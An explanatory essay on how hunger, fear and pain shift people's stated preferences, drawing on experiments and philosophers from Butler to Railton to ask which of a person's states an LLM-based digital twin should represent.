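# Whether people's preferences stay the same when they are hungry, afraid or full, and which state a digital twin should represent

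## The same person, different answers when hungry, afraid or full

Hunger, thirst, pain, fear, sexual desire and drug craving change what people want, and most of them can come and go within a day. Psychologists have studied these shifts since at least the 1960s, and economists have since tried to build them into theories of choice. The shifts now also matter for digital twins, which are computer models that researchers and companies build to answer questions as a particular person would. Anyone who claims that such a model holds a person's true values has to say which of the person's answers it copies, because the person may answer differently before and after lunch.

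A stated preference is what a person says they would choose or favour, as distinct from what they do. A value is a lasting concern, such as fairness or independence, that a person uses to judge options. Someone who has cared about their health for forty years may still ask for a chocolate bar at five o'clock, so a change in stated preferences is weak evidence of a change in values.

### Free snacks in Amsterdam

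For *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to 200 employees at banks, insurance companies, shops, a hospital and a university in Amsterdam. Each employee picked one snack to be delivered in one week, choosing from apples, bananas, Mars bars, Snickers bars, crisps and coated nuts. A separate panel had ranked the fruit as healthiest, but the employees saw no health labels.

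Half of them chose just after lunch and half in the late afternoon, when most people are hungry. Within each half, some expected delivery after lunch and others at around half past four or five, which made four groups of 50. A week later the experimenters came back at the promised time and asked each person what they wanted right then, without mentioning the earlier order.

| State when ordering | State expected at delivery | Ordered an unhealthy snack a week ahead | Took an unhealthy snack on the day |
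|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | about 92% |
| Full | Hungry | 56% | about 88% |
| Hungry | Full | 42% | about 82% |
| Full | Full | 26% | about 70% |

(The last column is arithmetic from the numbers of people who changed their minds.)

Expecting to be hungry at delivery raised the share of unhealthy orders by 30 percentage points among people who were full when they ordered, and by 36 points among people who were hungry. This is arguably just good planning. More surprisingly, being hungry when ordering also raised the share, by 16 points for a delivery after lunch and 22 points for one in the late afternoon, although that hunger would be long gone when the snack came. Both effects were statistically significant. The effect of future hunger looks larger, but the data are not enough to establish that it is.

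This is limited evidence about how the same person's choices change, because each employee placed only one advance order and the comparison is therefore between different groups of people. Read and van Leeuwen also didn't measure hunger. They inferred it from the time of day, but in the late afternoon people are tired and close to dinner as well as hungry.

The last column shows an effect separate from hunger. Of the 99 people who had ordered fruit, about 70 took something unhealthy on the day, while only about 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit. Even among people who were full both times, the share choosing something unhealthy rose from 26 to about 70 percent. Their appetite had not changed, so it can't explain the shift. Read and van Leeuwen attribute it to the extra weight people give to whatever is immediate. They compare these employees to smokers who promise to quit after one last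 cigarette, knowing how strong the desire is but leaving the self-control for later. A study that compared what people plan when calm with what they do when hungry would mix this effect with the effect of hunger.

### Hot and cold states

The theory behind the experiment came from the economist George Loewenstein, whose paper *Out of Control* (1996) grouped hunger, thirst, sexual desire, moods, emotions, pain and craving as "visceral factors". A visceral state, in this sense, is a bodily or emotional condition that is hard to ignore, feels good or bad in itself (usually bad), and changes how desirable other things are relative to each other.

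Loewenstein distinguished these states from tastes. A taste for barbecued chicken is information stored in memory, and it changes slowly. Hunger rises with deprivation or the smell of charcoal, passes after a meal, and leaves no lasting change in the person. The effect on welfare is also clearer for these states than for tastes. Someone in pain would obviously be better off without it, all else being equal, but whether they would be better off with different tastes is an abstract philosophical question.

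He did not think it irrational to act on such states. Eating when hungry and taking painkillers when in pain are sensible, and a slightly sleepy person who goes home early is probably making a reasonable trade. But a strong state crowds out nearly every goal except relief from it, and it can do this without impairing judgement. People with phobias typically know that the thing they fear is harmless, but the fear still stops them from acting on that knowledge. So a frightened person's behaviour may be a poor guide even to what that person believes at the time.

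A person is in a hot state when influenced by a visceral state such as hunger or fear, and in a cold state otherwise. The empathy gap is people's failure, in one state, to appreciate what they want or do in another. Loewenstein traced it partly to memory, because we recognise pain instantly when it arrives but can't summon it at will the way we can a face or a tune. In a survey he cites, 41 percent of respondents couldn't recall at all what a past pain had felt like, and none felt it again when they remembered it.

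He expected the gap to run mainly from cold to hot, with calm people underestimating what hunger or pain will do to them. He also listed an effect of present states on decisions about a future in which the state will be gone, but guessed that it was minor. The Amsterdam figures suggest that this effect is larger than he guessed, since it was sixteen points among people ordering a snack for a time when they expected to be full.

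### Three things "preferences change with state" can mean

In its most innocent sense the phrase means that the state changes how much good an option does. Write *u*(*x*, *s*) for the worth of option *x* to a person in state *s*. Suppose that for some employee the numbers are these:

| | Hungry | Full |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate bar | 10 | 2 |
| Apple | 6 | 3 |

She takes the bar when hungry and the apple when full. Her choice changes, but the four numbers stay the same all day. "The bar if I'm hungry, the apple if I'm not" is a single conditional preference, which in principle she could report at any hour. Loewenstein wrote preferences in this form, with the level of each visceral factor as a variable alongside what the person consumes.

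This can't be the full explanation. It implies that only the state at delivery should have mattered in Amsterdam, but full and hungry people ordered differently for the same five o'clock delivery (56 percent against 78).

The phrase can also refer to spillover, an effect of the state on choices unrelated to the need behind it. Hunger might make someone less patient about money, for example, or less generous to a charity. Because *u*(*x*, *s*) can take any values, it could represent this impatience by giving ten euros now a higher value when the person is hungry. But if every change of choice counts as a change in the good done, the formula explains nothing. An independent reason is needed to think that the option does the person more good in that state. There is plainly such a reason for food when someone is hungry, but not for a bookshop coupon.

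Researchers disagree about how common spillover is. Loewenstein expected hunger to make people more selfish but probably not to change their patience about money, as long as the money couldn't buy food. In *Domain-specific effects of hunger on attention and choice*, March, Ting and colleagues (2026) tested 70 people twice, once hungry and once fed, which avoids the problem of comparing different people. Hunger shifted choices towards tastier, less healthy food. They detected no effect on choices between a smaller coupon soon and a larger one later, or on how people split money with a charity.

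That null result is weaker than it may seem. The estimated effect on impatience was nearly as large as the effect on food choice (0.19 against 0.20 on the statistical model's scale) but less certain, and the food effect itself only just passed the usual threshold for significance. However, the eye-tracking data do support a difference between food and the other choices, because hungry participants looked longer at tasty food but not at the impatient or selfish options. The Psychonomic Society's *You are not yourself when you're hungry* reports that hunger did affect decisions about non-food items in an experiment on people who had fasted for ten hours.

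Finally, the state may distort a person's predictions about other states. In the example, if the employee is asked after lunch what the chocolate bar will be worth to her when she is hungry, she might say 6 when the true figure is 10. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin interpreted the Amsterdam results this way in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003). They treated the orders of people whose state would be the same at delivery (78 and 26 percent) as the true preferences, and the two figures in between as errors. On this reading, people correctly predict which way their tastes will change but underestimate by how much, an error called projection bias. In the paper's formal model, the predicted worth of an option lies between its present worth and its true future worth.

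The reading is plausible, but it relies on two assumptions. The first is that the orders show what employees expected to want, although the researchers asked them only which snack to bring them. An employee who was hungry at five o'clock may have known he would be full next time and still ordered the Snickers, because he was too hungry to care about next week. Read and van Leeuwen raise that possibility themselves. The second assumption is that the matching-state orders are the true ones, which already takes a side on which state should count. Someone who thinks people judge food best when they aren't hungry would see a different figure as the error.

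All three explanations can apply to one decision. Loewenstein describes a 1984 study in which a majority of pregnant women said they wanted to avoid anaesthesia during childbirth, and most of them reversed the decision once labour had begun. Perhaps relief is worth more to a person in pain. Perhaps the women had misjudged the pain, although those who had given birth before also reversed, which is evidence against ignorance as the explanation. Or perhaps the pain kept them from acting on a value they still held. The same two answers would be on record in each case, but someone building a model of one of these women would need to treat them differently depending on the explanation. If relief is worth more in pain, there is nothing to correct, and the builder only has to store the condition along with the answer. If she misjudged the pain, her earlier answer rests on a mistaken forecast. If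 the pain kept her from acting on a value she still held, the later answer looks suspect.

### Fullness is a state too

The distinction between "hot" and "cold" states fits appetite much less well than it fits terror or severe pain. It implies that people have a neutral state that reveals their underlying preferences, which is at least roughly plausible for terror or pain. But someone who has just eaten lunch is full, and fullness makes food less attractive just as hunger makes it more attractive. People can also mispredict what they will want while they are in the supposedly cold state. Read and van Leeuwen mention the familiar case of someone who finishes a huge dinner, believes they will never eat again, announces that they will skip breakfast, and then eats their usual breakfast.

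Experiments have the same problem. March and colleagues had everyone fast overnight before both sessions, and in one session gave them a protein shake with a quarter of their daily calories. The comparison measures the difference between a long fast and a long fast followed by a shake. That difference could be called the effect of hunger or the effect of the shake, and the data are equally consistent with either description.

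Loewenstein defined a "natural zero" for each visceral factor. For hunger, it is the level at which going without food makes the person feel neither better nor worse. This is a reasonable zero for comfort, but it doesn't follow that choices made at that level are more the person's own than choices made at other levels. Someone halfway between hungry and full still leans towards the apple or the bar partly because of how hungry they are. Calling one of these states the baseline takes a further argument, and people who make that argument disagree.

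### Which state a digital twin should represent

Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) note in *Who are you?* that the term "digital twin" comes from physical design and manufacturing. Applied to people, it now usually means a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce more of it, given one person's interviews, writings or survey answers. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) define its task in *Synthetic Personalities* as answering new questions as that person would. They built twins from a long-running German household survey and reached 78.8 percent accuracy at best. However, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) points out that low average error does not by itself show that a model has captured the individual.

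Kinzinger and Hartmann accept that every twin leaves out something about the person. The state in which the person answered is easy to leave out. Judging by the Amsterdam figures, a twin built from an employee's answers at five o'clock would tend to order more chocolate than one built from her answers after lunch, and a user who had only one of the twins would have no way to tell which one it was.

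There are four main views on which state the twin should represent. The calm view holds that a person's true preferences are the ones she has in calm, informed reflection, so the twin should answer as the employee would if she had time to think and wasn't hungry. The lived-state view holds that the preferences that count are those she will have when the outcome reaches her, so a twin choosing her five o'clock snack should pick what she will want at five o'clock. The endorsement view lets the person decide which of her states should represent her, so the builder has to ask her. The plural view holds that no single state contains her true values, so a twin that always answers from one state misrepresents her, even if it represents that state accurately.

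## The view that calm reflection shows what a person values

The view that calm reflection shows what a person values agrees with much ordinary advice, such as not shopping for food when hungry and leaving an angry email until morning. The philosophers who gave the best arguments for it were asking what it means to follow human nature, which moral judgments a theory of justice has to fit, which desires are rational, and what makes something good for a person. They weren't asking which of someone's answers a digital twin should copy, so their work has to be adapted to that question, and some of it adapts better than the rest.

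### Butler's "cool hour" and Rawls's considered judgments

In *Five Sermons*, which date from 1726, the English clergyman Butler argued against the view that following your nature means following whichever impulse is strongest. He imagined an animal that follows bait into a trap and dies. Butler saw nothing unnatural in the animal acting on its appetite. A man who foresees the same ruin but goes ahead for a present pleasure has also acted on his strongest desire, but Butler called his action unnatural. In human beings, he argued, "cool self-love", a steady concern for one's own interests, ranks above appetite even when appetite is stronger.

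This ranking is about authority rather than strength. Butler compared it to government, where someone can seize power without any right to it, and he thought of an appetite that overrules reflection as a usurper. The calm view needs this distinction because hunger and fear often override reflection. If the strongest motive determined what a person values, her true preference would be whatever she chose last.

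The phrase "cool hour" comes from a narrower claim. Butler wrote that when we sit down in a cool hour, we can't justify any pursuit to ourselves, even virtue, until we believe that it will make us happy or at least not work against our happiness. His claim is about what we can justify, and it doesn't settle whether the desires we feel at other times are any less our own.

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, used a similar idea to decide which moral judgments a theory should fit. He looked for principles that would reproduce people's sense of what is just, and compared this to a linguist's search for rules that reproduce native speakers' sense of which sentences are well formed. He excluded judgments that people make with hesitation, when "upset or frightened", or when they stand to gain from the answer, because he thought these were likely to be wrong or to reflect too much attention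 to one's own interests. He called the rest "considered judgments", which people make when the usual excuses for a mistake don't apply.

The builder of a digital twin also has to decide which answers to treat as data, and Rawls said that his criteria resemble those for considered judgments of any kind. Part of his reasoning doesn't transfer, though, because someone choosing a snack always stands to gain and is supposed to consider her own interests. Rawls also claimed that upset or frightened people are likely to be mistaken, but it isn't obvious what it would mean to be mistaken about which snack you want. He didn't think calm was enough, either. He expected some distortions to remain in considered judgments, and he thought people might well revise them after comparing them with different accounts of justice.

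### Brandt's test and Railton's adviser

Richard Brandt and Railton each tried to explain what could be wrong with a desire by asking what the person would want if she knew the facts. Loeb (1995) described this approach to individual good as "enormously popular".

Brandt proposed a test he called cognitive psychotherapy. In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, Velleman (1988) summarises it as a process in which a person repeatedly and vividly calls to mind the relevant findings of current science, along with other facts that rest on public evidence, without anyone telling her what she ought to want. A fact is relevant if it would have a specific effect on her desires, which presumably rules out news so gloomy that it would dampen all of them alike. Her rational desires are those she would have after this process.

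Hunger is an awkward case for this test. Learning the facts can remove a desire that rests on a false belief, such as a wish for a tonic that doesn't work. But a hungry employee who vividly imagines the sugar content of a chocolate bar is still hungry, and she may still want the bar however often she repeats the exercise. Brandt did say that the facts should come at an appropriate time. But if that means after lunch, she loses the desire because she has eaten, not because she has considered the facts.

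Railton, writing in 1986, avoided this difficulty by not asking whether the desire would go away. He imagined a version of an actual person, A, who has complete and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances and makes no errors in reasoning about means and ends. He called this version A+. Something is good for A if it satisfies an interest that A+ would want herself to have if she were about to be in A's position.

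His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but can't tell from how he feels, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, how little he will enjoy clear fluids, and what will happen if he doesn't drink them. Given this knowledge, Lonnie-Plus would want to want the clear fluids if he were in Lonnie's place.

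Railton asks what A+, the adviser, would want for A in A's actual condition, not what A+ would want for herself, which might be quite different. This makes his version of the calm view more flexible than it first appears. In the earlier example, the chocolate bar was worth more than the apple to the employee when she was hungry. An adviser who had just eaten would know this and, if nothing else were at stake, would tell her hungry self to take the bar. A digital twin that chose every snack as if it were half past one would therefore misapply Railton's idea. It should copy what a calm person wants for the person she will be at five o'clock, not what she wants for herself now.

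### The argument in steps

These texts suggest an argument that none of them gives in quite this form:

1. A strong state, such as terror or severe pain, narrows attention to whatever caused it or might end it.
2. A judgment that someone makes in that state therefore leaves out other things she cares about.
3. A judgment that leaves out things she cares about is worse evidence of her values than one that takes them into account.
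4. Calm, informed judgments leave out less.

It follows that calm, informed judgments are better evidence of her values.

Step 3 is hard to deny if values are lasting concerns. Step 1 has some support. Loewenstein argued that strong visceral states crowd out nearly every goal except relief, and Railton mentions the everyday suspicion that a few salient features of an option have captivated us. The eye-tracking data from March and colleagues also fit step 1, but only for food choices.

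Step 2 is weaker. An Amsterdam employee who ordered a Mars bar at five o'clock may have given her health less weight rather than forgotten about it. To count her choice as an error, a defender of the calm view has to show that she gave health too little weight, and the argument about attention can't show that. The argument works best for panic and agony, in which people may be unable to think about anything else, and gives little reason to discount ordinary hunger before dinner.

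The conclusion is also about evidence. Some defenders make the stronger claim that the preferences a person has in calm reflection *are* her true ones, by definition. The LessWrong post *Against Utilitarianism* distinguishes two views of what a person's response under ideal conditions does. On the first, the response tracks a fact that exists independently. On the second, which the post attributes to most philosophers who idealise, the response is what makes it a fact. If the first view is right, calm conditions are useful because they make the response more accurate, just as good light helps people read a thermometer. On the second view, there is no independent fact for the calm response to match, so it is unclear why calm should be privileged. Several philosophers have argued that someone who thinks a person's own desires determine her good has no principled reason to replace her actual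 desires with idealised ones.

Railton is closer to the evidential version than this criticism suggests. He held that facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances give Lonnie an interest in clear fluids, and that these facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would choose as he does. The evidential version is easier to defend. It also allows exceptions, because if calm answers are evidence of what a person values, some of them can be misleading.

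### Calm people and their knowledge of pain

One objection to step 4 is that a calm person doesn't know enough. Experimenters have repeatedly found that calm people mispredict what they will want in a hot state, so their judgments may leave out pain that they couldn't ignore if they were feeling it. If the woman planning her labour leaves out the pain, and during labour considers nothing else, it isn't clear which omission is worse.

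Brandt and Railton anticipated this objection by building the missing knowledge into their tests. Brandt requires the facts to be vivid, and Lonnie-Plus knows exactly how distasteful Lonnie will find the clear fluids. The objection therefore applies to actual calm people but not to the idealized ones. This reply defends the philosophical theory well, but it is much less useful to someone building a twin, who can only interview actual people. A good night's sleep before the interview can make them calm, but it doesn't give them the missing knowledge. Choosing people with experience may not provide it either, since the women in the 1984 childbirth study who had given birth before also reversed their decisions about anaesthesia.

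Calm and vivid knowledge may also be hard to combine. In a footnote, Railton concedes that giving someone the information needed to judge her interests may disturb her psychology and change what is being studied. He adds that ordinary surveys have the same problem, because reflecting on your preferences tends to alter them. He took this as a reason for caution and for developing a theory of such disturbances, but not for scepticism about interests in general. The difficulty seems worse for fear and pain than he allows. A person who fully grasps what a panic attack is like may start to feel afraid, and one who stays entirely calm may not have grasped it. Calm then has to be traded against knowledge, and neither Brandt's test nor Railton's includes a rule for how much of one to give up for the other.

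### One adviser for every experience

In the mid-1990s two philosophers argued that even someone who knew everything and remained calm couldn't do the adviser's job. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concluded that the approach is "unworkable". In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, Sobel argues that people are able to value things as they do largely because of the limitations that the theory removes. For example, part of the worth of a first trip abroad may lie in the traveller's never having been anywhere, and an adviser who already knows every country firsthand lacks that inexperience.

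Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, attacked the ideal of a "birds-eye point of view" from which a person could survey all her possible lives. Norlin (1995), reviewing the article, explains one of her arguments with ice cream. It is easy to imagine choosing between liquorice and peach because eating one of them doesn't change who you are. The choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness is different, because each life develops some sensibilities and stifles others. You normally have to be a certain kind of person to appreciate either life fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no settled character, and so no basis for preferring either life.

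Rosati also questioned whether the adviser's wishes would have any authority over the actual person. The adviser needs empathy to understand how an option affects the person's friends, but the actual person may have none. In Norlin's comparison, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving version of herself would want it.

Norlin was not convinced that Rosati had shown the ideal adviser to be impossible rather than very hard to imagine. He also noticed that her arguments apply only to *full* information, so they might not work against a theory based on what someone would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. Rosati, one of the best-known critics of the ideal adviser, gave up omniscience in her own proposal but kept the requirement of calm. The proposal refers to "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person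 has the available information and is free of emotional distress.

Railton partly answered the worry about definiteness by arguing that we can often say how a desire would change if one belief changed, and that a long series of small changes might lead from A to A+. He called it a "big 'if'" whether the order of the changes matters, and it could well matter. Someone who learns about the comforts of a quiet life before the excitements of a busy one may end up with different desires from someone who learns about them in the reverse order. Railton accepted, however, that several options might be equally good for a person.

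These objections are much weaker against a calm adviser on hunger than against one who compares whole lives. Most people go from hungry to full and back every day without becoming someone else, and they know both states well. The employee doesn't need to survey all her possible selves to decide what she should eat at five o'clock. Chronic pain and addiction are harder cases, because years of either can change what a person is able to care about. A smaller version of the problem remains for everyday states, because nobody is hungry and full at the same time, and a person comparing the two has to remember or imagine at least one of them. Allan Gibbard, whom Rosati cites, argued that comparing how well off someone is under different conditions of her life raises the same difficulty as comparing two people.

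Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, raises a difficulty that matters more for digital twins. We can easily see why Lonnie-Plus recommends clear fluids, because they are a means to health and we take it for granted that health is good for Lonnie. David's case is harder. He is miserable abroad and about to turn on the radio, unaware of a music festival near his flat. If we must already know that music is good for David to tell whether David-Plus would want him to go, the theory is circular. If we answer from David's present tastes, we rely on the attitudes that the theory was supposed to avoid relying on. And if David-Plus has learned to love music but David feels nothing when he hears it, David-Plus's enthusiasm gives David little reason to go.

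Railton could reply that he was defining what is good for David, not offering a way to find it out. But someone building a twin does need to find it out. The builder can learn from extra facts how a person should pursue their concerns, but much less about what those concerns are. The builder has to learn the concerns from the person, which brings back the question of which answers to use. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies to Rosati that the theory should count a person's ideals about who to be among their motivations. An adviser who respected those ideals would be less of a stranger to the person being advised, although such ideals are close to the second-order preferences on which the endorsement view relies.

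### The same facts, presented differently

Velleman objected that the result of Brandt's test depends on how someone presents the facts, because "vividly" is not a precise instruction. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90 in 100 people survive an operation, say that 10 in 100 die of it, or describe one of the ten. All of these are accurate, but a patient who went over one of them every morning for a month might come to feel differently about surgery than a patient who went over another. If so, the facts and the patient's psychology don't determine which desires are rational. Someone also has to choose the presentation, and it is hard to see how to do that without a view about what the patient ought to notice.

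One reply is to use all the presentations. A desire is robust if it survives every accurate way of describing the facts, and suspect if it survives none. This seems right but incomplete, because it doesn't settle the status of desires that survive some presentations and not others. It also faces Railton's "big 'if'" again, since the order of the presentations may affect the outcome. A defender of the calm view can accept these gaps if she treats calm answers as evidence, because evidence is often inconclusive. The gaps are a more serious problem for someone who wants a definition of the person's true preferences, because that definition wouldn't settle whether many of the person's desires count.

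The objection also applies in practice, because even a calm interview involves choosing how to present the facts. An interviewer who asks a healthy person about ventilators has to decide whether to show a photograph, and either choice may influence the answer.

### Emotions as evidence of value

The remaining objection is that strong emotions sometimes show people what they value better than calm does. A father at the beach looks up from his phone and can't see his daughter. For the next minute he cares about nothing except finding her. His attention has narrowed to what matters most to him, and the emails he was calmly answering now look trivial. Step 2 of the argument is true in this case, because his fear did leave things out, but it is misleading because those things deserved to be left out.

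In a sermon on compassion, Butler argued that people would neglect their own lives if hunger, thirst and weariness didn't prompt them, even though reason could tell them they need food and sleep. He thought reason alone would be just as inadequate in our dealings with others, and that people who suppress compassion withhold help that the poor can often get in no other way. He wanted reflection to govern the passions, but he regarded a person without passions as defective.

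Defenders of the calm view can say that the father's fear is evidence, which he evaluates through calm reflection. When he is calm that evening, he still thinks his daughter matters more than the emails. Someone with a phobia of spiders, once calm, decides that the spider didn't matter. The two fears may have been equally strong, so we can't tell from their strength which one revealed a value. Calm reflection at least separates them, and neither person could have made the comparison while terrified.

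It may help to distinguish integral emotions, which the decision itself causes, from incidental ones, which have an unrelated cause. If the father is still shaken an hour later and refuses a job offer because of it, his fear is incidental and is little evidence about the job. Rawls's rule against judgments people make when frightened is most convincing in cases like that. But the distinction doesn't settle every case, because a phobic person's fear of flying is integral to the decision whether to fly and may still be a poor guide to what she values.

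*Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a critical chapter on Brandt's theory, points out that his test, which he described as value-free, assumes the value of thought over intuition and emotion, and of self-scrutiny over spontaneous self-expression. The chapter doesn't object to this, because it holds that rational dialogue is impossible without some such assumption. That defence is fair when two people are arguing about what to do, but less satisfying when the task is to represent someone who distrusts her own reflections and has found over the years that she chooses friends and jobs better on impulse. She may endorse her impulses after thinking calmly about her record, and then the calm view can accommodate her. If she never reflects on it, a builder who insists on the calm view has to attribute to her a reflective opinion that she doesn't have.

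Anyone who holds the calm view therefore has to count emotion as part of the evidence, and leaving out everything people say when frightened is too crude a rule. It would be better to keep the frightened answer on record and ask the person about it once they are calm. The calm answer would still take priority when the two conflict. That seems reasonable for a phobia, but less so when the person has simply forgotten how bad things were.

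### Idealised wishes for a machine

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of artificial intelligence, took this idea much further in coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for what goal to give a machine far more capable than its makers. A machine that carried out people's present wishes would also act on their ignorance and passing moods. He suggested that it should instead work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes agreed.

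Yudkowsky's proposal covers all of humanity, whereas a digital twin represents one person, and it idealises far more than mood. But it has several of the problems described above. The machine would need to know whether the order in which people learned things affected where they ended up, and whether they would recognise the resulting wishes as theirs. *Against Utilitarianism* leaves open how far the philosophical objection to idealising applies to this plan. It may not apply with full force, because a rule for what a machine should do can be sensible without defining what is good. But a mistaken extrapolation would matter far more than it would for a twin, because the machine would act on its version of what people would want, possibly before anyone could object, whereas a twin that gets its owner's considered preferences wrong gives a bad answer that she can correct.

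## The view that the state in which the outcome is lived should decide

Read and van Leeuwen assumed that when an outcome is delayed, the relevant preferences are the ones the person will have when it arrives. An employee who is full when she orders food at one o'clock will be hungry when she eats it at five. On this view, her fullness can only mislead her, because it will have passed by then.

Railton's calm adviser would often agree with this view, because he asks what she would want for herself in the state she will actually be in. The two views differ when the adviser disapproves of what she will want. If he knows she will want the Mars bar at five but still thinks an apple would be better for her, a twin built on the calm view orders the apple, and one built on the lived-state view orders the Mars bar.

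The main argument for the lived-state view is that the person in the later state gets the result. People readily accept this when they choose for others. A host who is full doesn't serve his guests half portions. The comparison is imperfect because a guest goes home after dinner, while the employee who eats the Mars bar at five will also weigh herself in March, so the outcome reaches her in more than one state.

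### How much an outcome counts and how it feels

Economists usually infer how much people value an outcome from their choices. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, called this decision utility, the weight that an outcome gets in a choice. They contrasted it with experienced utility, which is how good or bad the outcome feels and is what Jeremy Bentham meant by "utility" in 1789. They imagined a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which shocks him whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't mind which toaster he uses. The toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utility.

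"The preferences she has when the outcome arrives" could mean what she wants at that moment or how the outcome feels to her. The two hardly differ for severe pain, but they might for chocolate. Even the Amsterdam employees who were full both times took far more unhealthy snacks on the day than they had ordered, apparently because the snacks were within reach. If wants at the time decide, they truly preferred the Mars bar, but if feelings decide, we would also have to know whether they enjoyed it.

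Experienced utility varies with bodily state, and Kahneman and colleagues give a reason it should. Pleasure prompts an animal to continue what it is doing and pain prompts it to stop, and neither would work unless it reflected the animal's current needs. For example, salt tastes better to someone whose body is short of sodium, and food stops being pleasant to someone who keeps eating when full.

A builder can't always find out how an outcome felt by asking about it the next day. In a cold-water experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 32 people held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to 15°C. When asked which trial to repeat, 69 percent chose the longer one, even though it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more.

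The proposed explanation is that people judge a past episode by roughly the average of its worst moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted. In one study of patients who had a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, the procedure lasted 23 minutes on average but varied a lot. The correlation between its length and the patient's overall rating was only 0.03. When people chose between written descriptions of a longer and a shorter trial, they almost always took the shorter one, so they do care about duration when they think about it.

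All these episodes were brief and people went through them passively, and Kahneman and colleagues call the findings illustrative. But the findings give a defender of the lived-state view a reason to distrust memory as well as prediction. The best evidence would be reports people make during the experience, for example when a beeper prompts them at intervals to record how they feel.

### Pain relief in childbirth

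Childbirth is perhaps the most persuasive example for the lived-state view. *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values* (Christensen-Szalanski, 1984) reports the childbirth study that Loewenstein described. Most of the women who wanted to avoid anaesthesia when asked about a month before the birth still wanted to avoid it in early labour, but changed their minds in active labour. A month after the birth, their preferences had moved back towards avoiding it.

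On the lived-state view, the answers a woman gives about pain relief during active labour should decide, because that is when she feels the pain. If a hospital withheld an epidural she was asking for because a digital twin built from her answers a month earlier had declined it, most people would think something had gone badly wrong. They would think so even if the twin had copied her earlier answers perfectly.

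The women gave the same answer before and after the birth and departed from it only when they were in severe pain, which gives the calm view some support. But because pain is so hard to recall, a woman a month after the birth may be little better able to judge it than she was a month before, and both calm answers may underestimate it. The paper's title suggests a different explanation by referring to discount functions, which describe how much less a cost or benefit counts the further away it is. If distant pain counts for little, a woman could know exactly how much labour will hurt, choose to go without anaesthesia, and still reverse her choice when the pain is immediate.

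Whether women are glad afterwards is less clear. *Maternal Satisfaction and Pain Control in Women Electing Natural Childbirth* (Kannan, Jamison and Datta, 2001) studied 47 women who had planned a natural childbirth, of whom 23 had one and 24 asked for an epidural during labour. The epidural group reported much less pain, but 88 percent of them reported being less satisfied with the experience than the women who had gone without. *Anesthesia and Analgesia-Related Preferences and Outcomes of Women Who Have Birth Plans* (Pennell, Salo-Coombs and colleagues, 2011) found a more positive result. Of 63 women with written birth plans, more than half had asked to avoid an epidural and 65 percent had one, but over 90 percent of those who had one said they were pleased.

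These findings are compatible, because some of the women whom Pennell and colleagues studied had never objected to an epidural, and a woman can be pleased with her care but less satisfied than someone whose birth went to plan. Neither study can show that the epidural caused the disappointment. Kannan and colleagues suggest that longer labours, more pain than expected, worry about the baby and a sense of having failed may have contributed. A sense of failure is a problem for anyone who says that only a woman's preference during labour should decide, because a woman who feels it is also living with the outcome.

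### The will to live from hour to hour

A passing state can affect a far more serious choice when a patient is dying. In *Will to live in the terminally ill*, Chochinov, Tataryn and colleagues (1999) studied cancer patients in palliative care, which aims to relieve suffering rather than cure. Of 585 patients admitted over about eighteen months, 168 were well enough to take part and agreed to. Twice a day, each patient marked the strength of their will to live on a 100-millimetre line.

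The median change was under 10 millimetres over every interval from 12 hours to 30 days. But each patient's largest change averaged 33 millimetres over 12 hours, 36 over a day, 49 over a week and 68 over 30 days. So the typical patient's rating changed little from one day to the next, but at some point it moved by about a third of the scale within 12 hours.

Chochinov and colleagues concluded that the will to live fluctuates substantially. But they relied heavily on the largest changes, which can come from unusual ratings, including careless marks on the line. The 30-day figure also includes only patients who kept giving ratings for that long. The medians suggest that the will to live is mostly stable, with occasional large swings. Some of these swings may well reflect the patient's state, since depression, anxiety, breathlessness and general well-being were the best predictors of the ratings.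 In a commentary also called *Will to Live in the Terminally Ill* (1999), Carver notes that anxiety and depression mattered more at first and breathlessness more as death approached.

More recently, Julião, Antunes and colleagues (2025), in *Total suffering and will to live in persons with life-limiting diseases*, asked 107 inpatients in Portugal and Spain to rate their will to live once a day for 30 days, and fitted a straight line to each patient's ratings. The line was roughly flat for three quarters of them, including 54 percent of all patients, whose will to live stayed strong. Will to live weakened in 22 percent and grew stronger in 3 percent. However, a flat line doesn't rule out large swings, since someone who alternated between 1 and 5 on the ten-point scale would have one. The cut-off for "flat" also seems to allow a drift of about three points over the month. A weaker will to live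 correlated moderately (0.57) with heavier symptoms overall.

The lived-state view can give a doctor reason not to rely only on what a patient says while she is suffering. Suppose a patient refuses treatment one evening while she is breathless, and the treatment would give her two more months. She will live those months through mornings as well as evenings, including hours when the breathlessness has eased. The doctor therefore has reason not to act on the evening's answer alone, and this reason does not depend on breathlessness having distorted her judgment. If the doctor can relieve the breathlessness, the state in which she will live those months changes too.

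### Treatment wishes before and after a hospital stay

An advance directive records which medical treatments a person would want if they became too ill to say. It is useful only if those wishes still hold when the illness comes. Researchers tested this by interviewing 401 people over 65 once a year for three years, asking each time whether they would want four life-sustaining treatments in four imagined cases of serious illness. They also interviewed 88 of these people after hospital stays of more than two days, on average two weeks after they went home.

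People wanted less treatment just after the hospital stay than they had wanted before it. Several months later, they wanted almost as much as they had before the stay. The drop was larger for resuscitation and artificial feeding than for less invasive treatments.

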